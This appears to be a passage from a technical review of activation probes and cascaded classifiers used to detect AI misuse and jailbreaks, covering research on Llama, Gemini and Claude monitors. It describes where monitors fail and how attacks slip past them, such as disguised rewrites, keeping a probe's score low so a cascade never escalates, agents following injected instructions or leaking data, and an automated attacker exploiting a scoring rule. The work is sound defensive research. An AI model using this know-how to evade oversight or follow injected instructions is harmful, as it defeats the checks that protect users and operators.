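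These results probably overstate the performance of all the monitors, because the researchers also removed ambiguous examples from the test sets. The probe did worse than nearly every alternative on the mental health posts, and the researchers could not identify why. Single words could also mislead it. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through the "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it once the researchers deleted "emergency". Training the probe on as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would run improved it noticeably, and with more examples it outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. But the researchers did not fine-tune the competing monitors on those examples, so that comparison favours the probe.

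Later work extends the design to conditions this study did not test. Google has built probes for very long prompts to Gemini, and Anthropic trains probes to score answers as the model generates them.

### Learning the phrasing instead of the harm

A probe can do well on its test data by learning a feature that merely accompanies harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts in public datasets. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. But when tested on a different dataset, HarmBench, one probe on Llama-3.1-70B flagged only 0.5% of the harmful prompts. It had been trained on a set of forbidden questions and a set of harmless instructions. Most HarmBench prompts are instructions, so the probe had probably learned to tell questions from instructions.

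To test this explanation more directly, the researchers replaced the harmful content of each prompt but kept its structure, so a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified 99.3% of the original HarmBench prompts correctly, but it also classified 79% of the harmless copies as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the copies, the error rate fell to 2%. Individual words also mattered, as the false positive rate was between 40% and 80% on the safe half of XSTest, which includes questions such as how to kill a Python process.

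These probes read only the last token, mostly at the last layer. McKenzie and colleagues got their worst results from reading only the last token. The choice of training data probably mattered more. On the public datasets, a classifier based on word counts did almost as well as the probes, which suggests that superficial cues were enough to separate the two classes. The attention probe was trained on pairs matched in length and style, which left fewer such cues to learn, and it far outperformed a similar word-based classifier on the high-stakes test sets.

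### Separate directions for harm and refusal

If detecting harm and refusing it are separate steps, as Frank's experiments suggested, a model's activations may still register harm after someone has talked it into complying. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for this in the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. They read the activations at the last token of the user's message, and again at the end of the markers that chat software adds after the message to mark the start of the model's turn.

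At the end of the message, the activations for harmful requests that the model went on to accept were closer to those for refused harmful requests than to those for harmless ones. At the end of the markers that follow the message, they were closer to those for accepted harmless requests. The earlier position therefore seemed to reflect whether the request was harmful, and the later one whether the model would refuse it. Llama 3 refused 58.9% of a set of harmful requests without the markers and 96.0% with them.

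The researchers defined a harmfulness direction as the average activations at the end of the message for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. They computed a refusal direction in the same way at the later position. Adding either direction to the activations could make a model refuse harmless requests, so they needed another test to distinguish the two. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Shifting a harmless request's activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly". Shifting them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which is the correct answer but also a word of refusal. The two directions therefore have different effects, and *HARC* (2026) later found that they diverge at certain layers in five model families.

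Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness signal into a monitor called Latent Guard. For each layer it computes

*s* = cos(*h*, μ_harmful) − cos(*h*, μ_harmless)

where *h* is the activations at the end of the message and each μ is an average over 100 labelled examples. If the average of *s* over all layers is positive, the guard classifies the request as harmful. The table compares its accuracy with that of Llama Guard 3, a text classifier, on prompts that each chat model had handled wrongly. The first figure in each cell is for Llama Guard 3 and the second for Latent Guard.

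| Prompts | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks, optimised by computer | 100% / 100% | 99.2% / 91.0% | 97.8% / 100% |
| Successful jailbreaks, persuasive wording | 0% / 41.6% | 6.8% / 65.0% | 17.8% / 75.0% |
| Successful jailbreaks, templates | 76.0% / 100% | 50.0% / 100% | 91.4% / 53.5% |
| Plain harmful requests that the model accepted | 45.5% / 93.9% | 37.3% / 59.3% | 59.4% / 54.6% |
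| Harmless requests that the model refused | 84.4% / 100% | 50.0% / 78.5% | 50.0% / 91.6% |

Latent Guard did better in most comparisons, using 200 examples and almost no extra computation. However, it was little better than chance on two of the Qwen2 sets and missed more than half of the persuasive prompts on Llama 2. Some persuasive prompts reduced the harm signal, so the activations do not always indicate harm after a successful jailbreak. The comparison included no ordinary requests, so the false positive rate on everyday traffic is unknown.

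The harm signal was more durable under fine-tuning. After Zhao and colleagues trained the models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models complied with new harmful requests, but the harm scores of those requests barely changed. This was a narrow test because the training wasn't intended to alter the activations. Attackers with access to a model's weights have evaded monitors of this kind.

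### Successful attacks with lower scores

A year later, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, reported that internal harm scores "anti-rank" successful jailbreaks, meaning that attacks that work tend to score lower than attacks that fail. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each once in plain form and once wrapped in a jailbreak template. Llama Guard 3 judged whether each answer was harmful.

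One method computed its score from the model's attention instead of a weighted sum of activations. It inserted a short learned sequence near the start of the prompt and measured how strongly 20 attention heads attended to this sequence from the prompt's final position. A classifier trained on labelled harmful and harmless prompts converted these measurements into a score.

Wrapping the harmful requests raised the share that drew a harmful answer from 5% to 27%. The AUROC for separating harmful requests from harmless ones fell from 0.936 to 0.803. The AUROC for separating the 27 wrapped attacks that worked from the 73 that failed was 0.220 (95% range 0.109 to 0.343), so a successful attack scored higher than a failed one in only about 22% of pairs.

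They also set a threshold intended to flag 5% of harmless prompts.

| Wrapped harmful requests | Total | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 27 | 4 | 23 |
| Attacks that failed | 73 | 31 | 42 |

Most of the requests the filter blocked would not have gotten a harmful answer anyway. The filter still reduced harmful answers from 27 to 23, and it stopped about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would with the same number of harmless prompts wrongly blocked.

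Several other internal measurements on Llama showed the same reversal, including one of the model's tendency to refuse. The reversal was stronger on Qwen, where only 10 attacks succeeded, and absent on Mistral, which already complied with 68% of the plain harmful requests. A second judge model counted only 14 successes on Llama, though the AUROC stayed at 0.220. Few attacks succeeded and no person checked the labels, so the direction of the result is better established than its size.

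The two studies mostly measure different things. Zhao and colleagues asked whether successful attacks look harmful at all, while Luo and colleagues asked whether they look more harmful than failed ones. Suppose harmless requests had harm scores of 0.2, successful attacks 0.6 and failed attacks 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 would catch every attack, even though the AUROC for using higher scores to pick out successful attacks from failed ones would be 0.

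The studies disagree on how much of the harm signal remains. Latent Guard caught every successful template attack on two Llama models, whereas Luo and colleagues' filter missed 23 of 27 on a third. Part of the difference may come from where each method reads the model. Luo and colleagues measure attention from the final position of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly a refusal signal. In the training data for a harm score, the harmful requests are usually also the ones the model refuses, so a classifier could learn to detect the coming refusal instead of the harm. It would then give successful attacks low scores, because the model does not refuse them. Nobody has yet tested this by running Latent Guard on Luo and colleagues' matched prompts at a fixed false positive rate.

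The model's internal state contains information about whether an attack will succeed before the model answers. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on attack outcomes, using the same internal measurements, and it predicted success with an AUROC of 0.930. The AUROC was 0.875 on a type of template absent from training and 0.725 on a separate collection of jailbreak prompts. A developer could therefore train a probe to predict which attacks will work, but would have to collect outcomes from the model the probe is meant to protect.

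### From a score to an alarm

Even a probe trained on the right target may not be usable as an alarm. AUROC averages over every threshold, while an operator has to choose one, usually one that gives very few false positives. Suppose 20 of 1,000 harmless conversations score above every harmful one and the other 980 score below them all. The AUROC is 0.98, but an operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless conversations has to set the threshold among those top 20, and so misses every harmful conversation.

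Gao's *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found a less extreme version of this on McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes data. A monitor that combined a probe with word statistics had an AUROC of 0.957. With thresholds meant to keep the false positive rate below 5% and 10%, it caught 64% and 74% of the high-stakes cases. The actual false positive rates were only 0.7% and 2.3%, because a threshold chosen to stay under a limit with high confidence needs a safety margin, and that margin caused some of the missed detections.

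The problem was worse for agents. Gao tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which data returned by a software tool contains planted instructions that the agent may wrongly follow. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, tried each case ten times. The probe used the agent's activations just after the planted text arrived to predict whether it would follow the instructions. One version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.922 over individual attempts, but at the threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once. The main version caught two. At the threshold set for 10% false alarms, the main version caught 20, but it raised false alarms in 18.7% of the cases with safe attempts because the threshold did not transfer from the data used to set it. The detection rates are provisional because Gao had required at least 40 unsafe cases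 for a firm conclusion.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with each check of an agent, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with each attempt. If each check has a 5% false positive rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% for five checks, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. In practice, false alarms cluster in the same tasks, which lowers this chance somewhat. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe for detecting leaks by a Qwen3-32B agent. A threshold that nominally flagged 5% of the agent's calls to the model flagged at least one call in 59% of episodes, compared with the 69% expected if flags were independent. That rate may be acceptable if a flag sends one call for review, but not if it shuts the agent down. A stricter threshold, set for whole episodes, caught only 26% of the leaking episodes by the time of the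 first leak.

Setting a threshold for whole tasks takes many different tasks, because ten attempts at one task count as only one independent case. If a threshold caused false alarms in 5% of harmless cases, the chance of seeing none in 59 independent cases would be 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%. An operator therefore needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. Another of Gao's tests, on a web-browsing agent, had an AUROC of 0.874 but only 23 independent harmless cases. No threshold could meet even the 10% limit with 95% confidence, so the monitor never raised an alarm.

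A probe with a higher AUROC can be a worse alarm. In an exploratory experiment with a probe that predicted refusals, Gao trained it to do well specifically at low false positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold set for 10% false positives, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the actual false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. With a 5% limit, the same approach cut detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

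Text monitors have to meet the same requirements, and on agents they may do no better than probes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compares the two at spotting sabotage in individual steps of an agent's work. One probe beat every text monitor in both AUROC and the share of sabotage caught at a 1% false positive rate. The thresholds were set on the same harmless steps used in the test, which treats the monitors equally but doesn't show how many false alarms they would raise on new work.

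## Google's misuse probes for Gemini

Research probes are mostly used on short texts. Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once, enough for several large codebases, and a harmful request can be anywhere in that input. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues described probes that Google DeepMind had built for inputs of that length.

Google's probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of its faster and cheaper models, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard for any monitor to identify, because a programmer looking for holes in her own company's software asks much the same questions as someone planning to break into it.

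The probes act on the input. Kramár and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test them on answers, so their results don't show whether a probe would detect an answer that turns harmful halfway through.

### Short training prompts and nine test sets

The small training set contained 1,928 short requests for help with attacks, 1,206 short samples of ordinary traffic, and 41 conversations in which a harmful purpose emerges over several messages. The researchers saved the activations from a layer halfway up the model. In most of their designs, a small neural network processes each token's activations before the probe scores them.

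Google's researchers trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. The choice of design mattered much more than the starting point. With a typical start, the best design had an error of 2.5% on the paper's combined measure, compared with 6.4% for a linear probe that averages its token scores. Picking the best of the 100 starts usually lowered the error by only about 0.3 percentage points.

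The test sets deliberately differ from the training data. Four contain harmless prompts: short ordinary requests, long ordinary requests, short hard negatives, and hard negatives spread over a conversation. Five contain attacks: short requests, long prompts, conversations, known jailbreaks, and requests that another Gemini model rewrote to disguise them. To make the long harmless prompts, the researchers surrounded real coding requests with code from public collections. These prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made the long attacks in a similar way, then removed those built from requests in the training data, which left 436 of 2,147.

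### Why averaging fails on long prompts

Imagine a prompt of 100,000 tokens in which ten tokens form a harmful request and score 5, while the other 99,990 are harmless code and score −1. The average is

(10 × 5 − 99,990 × 1) ÷ 100,000 = −0.9994

which is almost exactly the score of a prompt with no harmful request in it. In a prompt of 20 tokens, the same ten would have raised the average to 2. A threshold of 0 would catch the short prompt and miss the long one.

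An attention probe can give the suspicious tokens more weight. Its output depends on each token's harm value, *v*ₜ, and attention score, *s*ₜ:

output = Σₜ *e*^*s*ₜ *v*ₜ ÷ Σₜ *e*^*s*ₜ

If the ten harmful tokens have an attention score of 4 and the rest have 0, each harmful token counts about 55 times as much as a harmless one. The output is then 4.89 for the 20-token prompt but −0.97 for the 100,000-token prompt. To bring the longer prompt's output above 0, each harmful token would have to count about 2,000 times as much as a harmless one, and training on short prompts does not push a probe toward such extreme weights.

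MultiMax, one of the designs that Kramár and colleagues propose, replaces the weighted average with the highest value:

output = maxₜ *v*ₜ

The output for the invented prompt is now 5 at any length. But the probe is more likely to flag a harmless prompt by mistake if the prompt is long. If one harmless token in a million has a value above the threshold, the probe has a 0.1% chance of flagging a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a 59% chance of flagging one of 900,000 tokens.

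The rolling-window probe is a compromise. It computes the attention-weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest of these averages:

output = maxₜ ( Σⱼ *e*^*s*ⱼ *v*ⱼ ÷ Σⱼ *e*^*s*ⱼ ), with *j* running from *t* − 9 to *t*

The ten-token request still produces a 5, however much code surrounds it. A single token with a value of 5 among nine neighbours at −1 produces only −0.4 if all ten have the same attention score, so one stray token is less likely to trigger the probe.

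These formulas describe one head, meaning one set of learned weights for *s* and *v*. The probes combine the outputs of 10 heads, or 20 in some versions.

The table shows how the designs performed on long prompts, alongside Gemini models that the researchers instructed to classify the same text. The last column is the combined error over all nine test sets.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Combined error |
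|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Rolling-window probe (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Rolling-window probe, scored with MultiMax | 1.73% | 1.85% | 2.50% |
| MultiMax probe, 10 heads | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
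| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.42% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.41% | 0.2% | 3.71% |

The averaged linear probe and the ordinary attention probe missed nearly all the long attacks, as expected from the arithmetic. The MultiMax probes caught almost all of them but flagged far too much harmless code. A probe trained with attention and then scored with MultiMax flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. Length is a problem for language models too, since Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three, missed more than half of the long attacks.

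The attention probe could also handle long prompts when trained on them, but this made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for so many tokens did not fit in the processors' memory and had to be moved in and out. The rolling-window probe did nearly as well after training only on short prompts. This is its main practical advantage, since a developer may want to retrain a probe every time somebody finds a new attack.

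### The weights behind the ranking

The combined error uses the same weights with which Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold. The published totals fit this formula, in which each rate is an average over the test sets of its type:

error = (50 × ordinary false positives + 5 × misses + 2 × hard-negative false positives) ÷ 57

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the three averages are 0.5%, 11.5% and 16.9%, which gives 2.04%.

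There are two ordinary sets and five attack sets, so one percentage point of false positives on one ordinary set raises the combined error as much as 25 points of misses on one attack set. As a result, the attention probe, which missed 88% of the long attacks, has a lower combined error than the ten-head MultiMax probe, which missed 0.4% of them but flagged 7.76% of long harmless prompts.

Weighting ordinary traffic heavily makes sense for a product whose users are nearly all harmless. Averaging over attack sets is harder to defend, because for a safeguard against deliberate misuse, performance on the worst set probably matters more than the average. Long attacks make up a fifth of that average, but an attacker who discovers that long prompts get through will send only those.

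The researchers first gave misses a weight of 1. They report that this led to extremely high miss rates, so they raised the weight to 5. They publish both sets of results.

| Monitor | Combined error, misses weighted 1 | Combined error, misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling-window probe (selected) | 0.88% | 2.64% |
| Rolling-window probe, scored with MultiMax | 0.95% | 2.50% |
| Attention probe | 0.94% | 3.53% |
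| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.94% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.32% | 2.04% |

Flash moved from eighth place to first, although none of its classifications changed. The prompted models have no threshold to adjust, so their error rates are the same in both columns and only the weights differ. The probes' thresholds also changed. With the earlier weights, the selected probe missed 10% of long attacks and 70% of the disguised requests.

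The paper contradicts itself about which monitor performed best. Its text states that the rolling-window probe scored with MultiMax outperforms all the language models, but its main table gives that probe an error of 2.50%, worse than both Flash and Pro. No probe beat Flash on the final measure. The text's claim would have been nearly true with the earlier weights, so it may be left over from an older draft.

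Many of these differences are also too small to rely on. When the researchers resampled their 100 training runs, the selected probe beat the ordinary attention probe more than 99.6% of the time, but it beat the best design from an automated search only 51% of the time. The version scored with MultiMax had a lower error, but the researchers chose the selected probe because its results varied less. The best argument for the probes is that they come close to Flash's accuracy with a tiny fraction of the compute needed to run Flash on every prompt.

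### Borderline questions and disguised attacks

The other test sets show where the selected probe and the language models make different mistakes.

| Test set | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary requests, flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Short hard negatives, flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% | 6.71% |
| Hard-negative conversations, flagged | 11.48% | 19.67% | 13.11% |
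| Short attacks, missed | 8.58% | 8.58% | 16.01% |
| Attack conversations, missed | 26.25% | 13.51% | 20.85% |
| Known jailbreaks, missed | 2.41% | 8.74% | 10.64% |
| Disguised attacks, missed | 42.46% | 20.65% | 33.87% |

The probe wrongly flagged fewer hard negatives than Flash did, and only about half as many of the short ones. These sets are small, though. The published percentages fit totals of 149 short requests and 61 conversations, which would mean that the probe flagged 10 short requests and 7 conversations, while Flash flagged 21 and 12. A few different examples could have changed the comparison noticeably.

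A rate of 0.7% on ordinary traffic is high for a system that blocks requests, and it is seven times the rate at which Cunningham and colleagues compared their classifiers. Kramár and colleagues made their test harder by choosing thresholds on non-coding requests and testing on coding requests, which look more like cyberattack questions. Even so, the probe would need a stricter threshold or a second check before a developer could let it block requests on its own.

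The probe was weakest on disguised attacks, missing 183 of the 431 in the test set, while Flash missed 89. On known jailbreaks, the probe did much better than Flash. The difference may come from how the researchers made each set. They applied known jailbreak techniques mechanically to harmful requests, so much of the original wording probably survived. For the disguised set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request in full. The probe was trained on about 2,000 direct requests and may have learned what such requests usually look like, while Flash can use its general reading ability to work out what a rewritten request means.

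Rewriting could also have made some requests harmless, which would make the monitors look worse than they are, so the researchers used a language model to check that Gemini's answers were still harmful. In their attack experiments, they counted an attempt as successful only if it got past the monitor and drew an answer at least as harmful as the one a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request.

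The researchers call this set "adaptive red teaming", although its attacks do not respond to the probe. The attacking model had one attempt at each request, using instructions that the researchers had improved with an automated search, which raised its success rate from 20% to 26%. They had first tried giving the attacker up to ten turns and telling it after each one whether it had got past the monitor and whether the answer was harmful. They ran this 20 times on each of 100 requests and compared it with repeating the first turn. For example, if 4 of 20 first attempts at a request worked, ten independent attempts would have an 89% chance of at least one success. Across the 100 requests, repeating the first turn succeeded more often than the attacker that learned from feedback, whatever the number of turns.

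So the automated attacker was poor at learning, and we can infer little from its results about how well the probes would withstand a person who learns well.

Kramár and colleagues write that they are a long way from robustness to attack in this domain, even on the known jailbreaks, all of which came from publicly available methods. Some of the apparent errors may come from wrong labels in the test data, but they don't think this explains most of them.

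### Automating the search for a better probe

The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, to design probes. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, and the versions that score best become examples for the next round. The system started from a simple attention probe and produced and tested about 2,500 designs.

The search arrived at something like MultiMax by itself, and its best design takes both the highest and the lowest value over all the tokens. The researchers report that the search closed about half the gap between the original probe and a perfect one, but they measured this with an earlier set of weights. On the final measure, the error fell from 3.53% for the attention probe to 2.53%, a little over a quarter. The researchers think part of the apparent progress during the search was noise, because some random starting points score well by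 chance. The search's validation data also included some long prompts, which partly explains its success at that length.

When Kramár and colleagues used the same system to improve the attacker's instructions, it sometimes found prompts so long that they crashed the server, and the scoring rule counted the missing answer as a success. The team changed the rule and advises others to expect such failures, which they found common.

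### Two thresholds and a second opinion

Probes and language models make different mistakes at very different prices, so it makes sense to combine them. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe scores every prompt and two thresholds, *t*₀ and *t*₁, divide the results:

- below *t*₀, the system lets the prompt through
- above *t*₁, it flags the prompt
- in between, it asks a language model to decide

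If *t*₀ is −1 and *t*₁ is 2, for example, a prompt that scores −3 goes straight to Gemini, one that scores 4 is flagged, and one that scores 0.5 is checked again. The two limits do not have to be equally far from the probe's usual threshold. A developer who especially wants to avoid blocking harmless requests can raise *t*₁ without changing *t*₀.

To find the best pair, the researchers start from a system that sends every prompt to the language model, then work out what happens as the probe takes over. If the probe clears the *k* prompts with the lowest scores, the error changes by

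*L*(*k*) = Σ ( loss if the probe clears the prompt − loss from the language model's decision )

summed over those *k* prompts. A similar function, *R*(*k*), covers the prompts with the highest scores, which the probe flags. Moving one threshold doesn't affect the decisions at the other end, so the two functions simply add up, and a program can keep choosing whichever end adds less error for each call it saves.

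Suppose that letting the probe clear the 600 lowest-scoring of 1,000 prompts changes no decisions, while letting it clear the next 200 adds two misses. If letting it flag the 50 highest-scoring prompts corrects an error by the language model, the program would have the probe flag those 50 before letting it clear the next 200.

The same calculation explains why, past a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model made the combined system less accurate, even though the language model has the lower error overall. When the probe is very confident, it is usually right, and the language model occasionally replaces its correct answer with a wrong one.

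When the selected probe is paired with Flash, the best combination sends 8% of prompts to Flash according to its label in the paper, but about 3% according to an appendix. At the higher figure, the system would call Flash for roughly one in every 12 prompts, and the probe itself would add very little cost. Pairing the probe with Gemini 2.5 Pro instead gave worse accuracy at every level of cost, even though the cost figures exclude the reasoning Pro does before it answers.

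The cascades made fewer errors than the language models alone. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison between probes, because the researchers drew the curves by trying thresholds on the test data and most of the uncertainty ranges overlap. The researchers argue that adjusting so few thresholds could not distort the results much.

A cascade also misses disguised attacks that the probe scores well below *t*₀, because it treats them as harmless and doesn't send them to Flash. The range between the thresholds is narrow, with only 3% to 8% of prompts going to Flash, and the published results don't show how many of the 183 missed attacks fell inside it. McKenzie and colleagues suggested a much wider filter for their high-stakes probe, which would pass on 20% to 40% of the low-stakes conversations.

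A developer with a fixed budget could meet it exactly by choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds. Kramár and colleagues advise against this for misuse detection, because an attacker could resend the same prompt until the random choice let it through. They also prove that the combination with the lowest error never needs randomness, so avoiding it does not reduce accuracy.

### From the tests to the product

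Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the successful deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. However, they measured error rates for research probes on test sets, and the rates on live traffic could be higher or lower.

The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published two months before the paper, sets out Google's general policy on cyber requests. The possible guardrails it lists include fine-tuning, input processing and filters on users' queries. It does not mention activation probes, though a probe that reads the prompt could count as a query filter. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges in Google's tests but none of 13 newer ones that simulate a complete attack. From these results, Google judged that the model had crossed its early-warning threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level, and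 it kept its safeguards as a precaution.

Under the policy, the model should help with several kinds of request that closely resemble the hard negatives: analysing publicly known vulnerabilities, discussing defensive coding, and answering general questions about attack methods if they name no target and the information is easy to find. A probe that flags 6.71% of short hard negatives would therefore sometimes block help that Google wants Gemini to give. The weight of 2 shows that the researchers considered occasional errors of this kind acceptable.

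Reading answers as well as prompts would need little extra computation. As each new token arrives, an attention probe can update its output without going back over the earlier ones:

new output = old output + β × (*v* − old output)

Here *v* is the new token's value and β is its share of the total attention weight so far. Each head has to store only two numbers, however long the text is. The rolling-window probe also has to store the scores of the last ten tokens and the highest average so far.

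By autumn 2026 Google was also restricting who could use its strongest model. Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Gemini 4 Argon went only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts at first, and that Google designed it to refuse requests that could help with cyberattacks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the model's training separately from its runtime safeguards, account enforcement and trusted-access programme. Vetting lowers the share of attackers among users but raises the share of hard negatives (harmless requests that resemble misuse), because security experts routinely ask about vulnerabilities. A threshold tuned on the general public's prompts would probably flag these experts far more often than it flags the public.

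## Anthropic's combined system: a probe on every exchange, a classifier on the few it flags

Anthropic's exchange classifier used a language model the size of Claude Haiku to read every answer together with its prompt, and most of that computation went to conversations unrelated to weapons. Google dealt with the same waste by using a probe to classify the easy cases. Cunningham and colleagues arrived at a similar design in two steps.

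Their first cascade used two text classifiers. A small one read every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a larger one, which was built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and took about three times as much compute to run. Because a flag from the small classifier led only to a second reading, the researchers could set its threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of the attacks in their own collection. The cascade used 27.8% as much compute as the original pair of input and output classifiers, while the exchange classifier used 150% as much. Part of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software.

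The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute, because it read every exchange, while the large one used three times as much compute per exchange but read only one in ten. To save much more, the researchers had to reduce the compute used by the first stage, so they replaced the small classifier with a probe. On a model with 46 layers, a probe that reads all of them needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

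Using the published figures, removing the small classifier reduces the total from 27.8 to 6.4. The probe also passes on 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%, which reduces the total further to 3.5. This matches the relative computation that Cunningham and colleagues report, which is about 40 times lower than the exchange classifier's. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

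### How the two scores combine

The combined system, which Anthropic described in January 2026, guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. As the model writes, the probe scores each token from the model's activations and keeps a running average. When the average passes an escalation threshold, the Haiku 4.5 classifier reads the exchange, and the system computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

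Both scores are logits, the raw numbers that the logistic function turns into probabilities. A logit of 0 means a 50% probability of harm, and a positive logit means a higher one.

Suppose a pharmacology student asks how the antidote to a nerve agent works, and both the escalation threshold and the final threshold are 0. Partway through the answer, the probe's average rises to 2, a probability of 88%. The classifier then reads the exchange and gives it −3, a probability of 5%. The final score is

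0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−3) = −0.25

or about 44%, so the answer continues and the student never notices the check. If the system had averaged the two probabilities with the same weights, the result would have been 51% and the answer would have stopped. Averaging logits gives more influence to whichever monitor is more certain.

The classifier can't always override the probe. If the probe's score had been 4, the final score would have been 0.85 and the student would not have received the answer. In Google's cascade, by contrast, the language model decides every case that reaches it.

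The probe also determines which exchanges reach the classifier. Suppose the probe scores an attack at −1 and the classifier would score it at 6. The weighted score would be 2.15, well above the final threshold, but the system never computes it because the probe's score is too low for escalation. An attacker who keeps the probe's score low for the whole answer therefore gets past both monitors.

### Judging an answer before it is finished

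Each exchange in the training data has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score the answer while the model is still writing it. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier had the same problem, and ordinary training made it give middling scores to harmless openings that often led to harm. Cunningham and colleagues wanted a probe that would score such an opening as harmless and raise its score only when the harmful part began, so they made two changes to the training.

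The first was to average the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

average at token *t* = ( *z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅ ) ÷ 16

where *z* is the logit for a single token. If one stray token scores 12 and the fifteen before it score −2, the average is about −1.1, so the stray token causes no alarm. Sixteen tokens in a row that each score 3 average 3. Google's rolling-window probe uses a similar idea to find short harmful passages in long prompts.

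When the system is running, it uses an exponential moving average instead:

new average = old average + β × (*z* − old average)

with a constant β between 0 and 1. The software then has to store only one number between tokens, not the last 16 scores. The probe therefore trains with one kind of average and runs with another. The researchers did not try training with the moving average, since the window already worked well.

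The second change was to the loss. Instead of treating every position in the exchange equally, training gives each one a weight that depends on its smoothed score, *z̄*ₜ:

loss = Σₜ *w*ₜ × −[ *y* log *p*ₜ + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*ₜ) ]

*w*ₜ = *e*^(*z̄*ₜ/τ) ÷ Σ *e*^(*z̄*/τ)

Here *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and *p*ₜ is the probability that corresponds to *z̄*ₜ. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores, and the researchers set it to 1. A position with a score of 3 then counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4.

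The table compares this loss with a plain average for two invented exchanges of 120 positions.

| Exchange | Plain average | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful: 100 positions at −4, then 20 at 3 | 3.36 | 0.07 |
| Harmless: 119 positions at −4, one at 3 | 0.04 | 2.75 |

In the harmful exchange, the probe gives the harmless opening low scores and the harmful part high scores, as the researchers want. The plain average still penalizes it heavily for the opening, while the weighted loss barely does. In the harmless exchange, the probe makes one confident mistake. This barely raises the plain average, even though a single flag ends the answer in use. The weighted loss penalizes the mistake severely.

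A probe can't reduce the weighted loss by giving every position a low score, because the weights always add up to 1. If every position in a harmful exchange scored −4, all would have equal weight and the loss would be about 4.

Each change reduced the attack success rate when used alone, and the two together reduced it most. The combination did better than the running maximum that Sharma and colleagues used for their output classifier. A 16-token window did better than much shorter or longer ones. Reading all the layers gave an attack success rate of about 1.4%, and reading fewer did worse.

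The probe needed only a quarter of the available training data. Its training labels in these experiments were probabilities from a text classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4, though yes-or-no labels worked about as well. Cunningham and colleagues also found it faster to recompute the model's activations during training than to save and reload them.

### Why a probe and a text classifier work well together

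In the static test on earlier human attacks, which matched the monitors' flag rates on WildChat, the probe stopped more attacks than the small text classifier and almost as many as the one built on Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests. WildChat consists mostly of everyday conversations, so two monitors can flag the same share of it and still flag very different shares of harmless chemistry questions. When the probe is the first stage, most of these false positives don't interrupt the answer, because the classifier checks the exchange first. But the probe also supplies 55% of the final score, so some of its extra false positives on science could end in refusals.

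Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's gave a much lower attack success rate than either had alone. Averaging the scores of the two text classifiers gave only a modest improvement and needed more computation.

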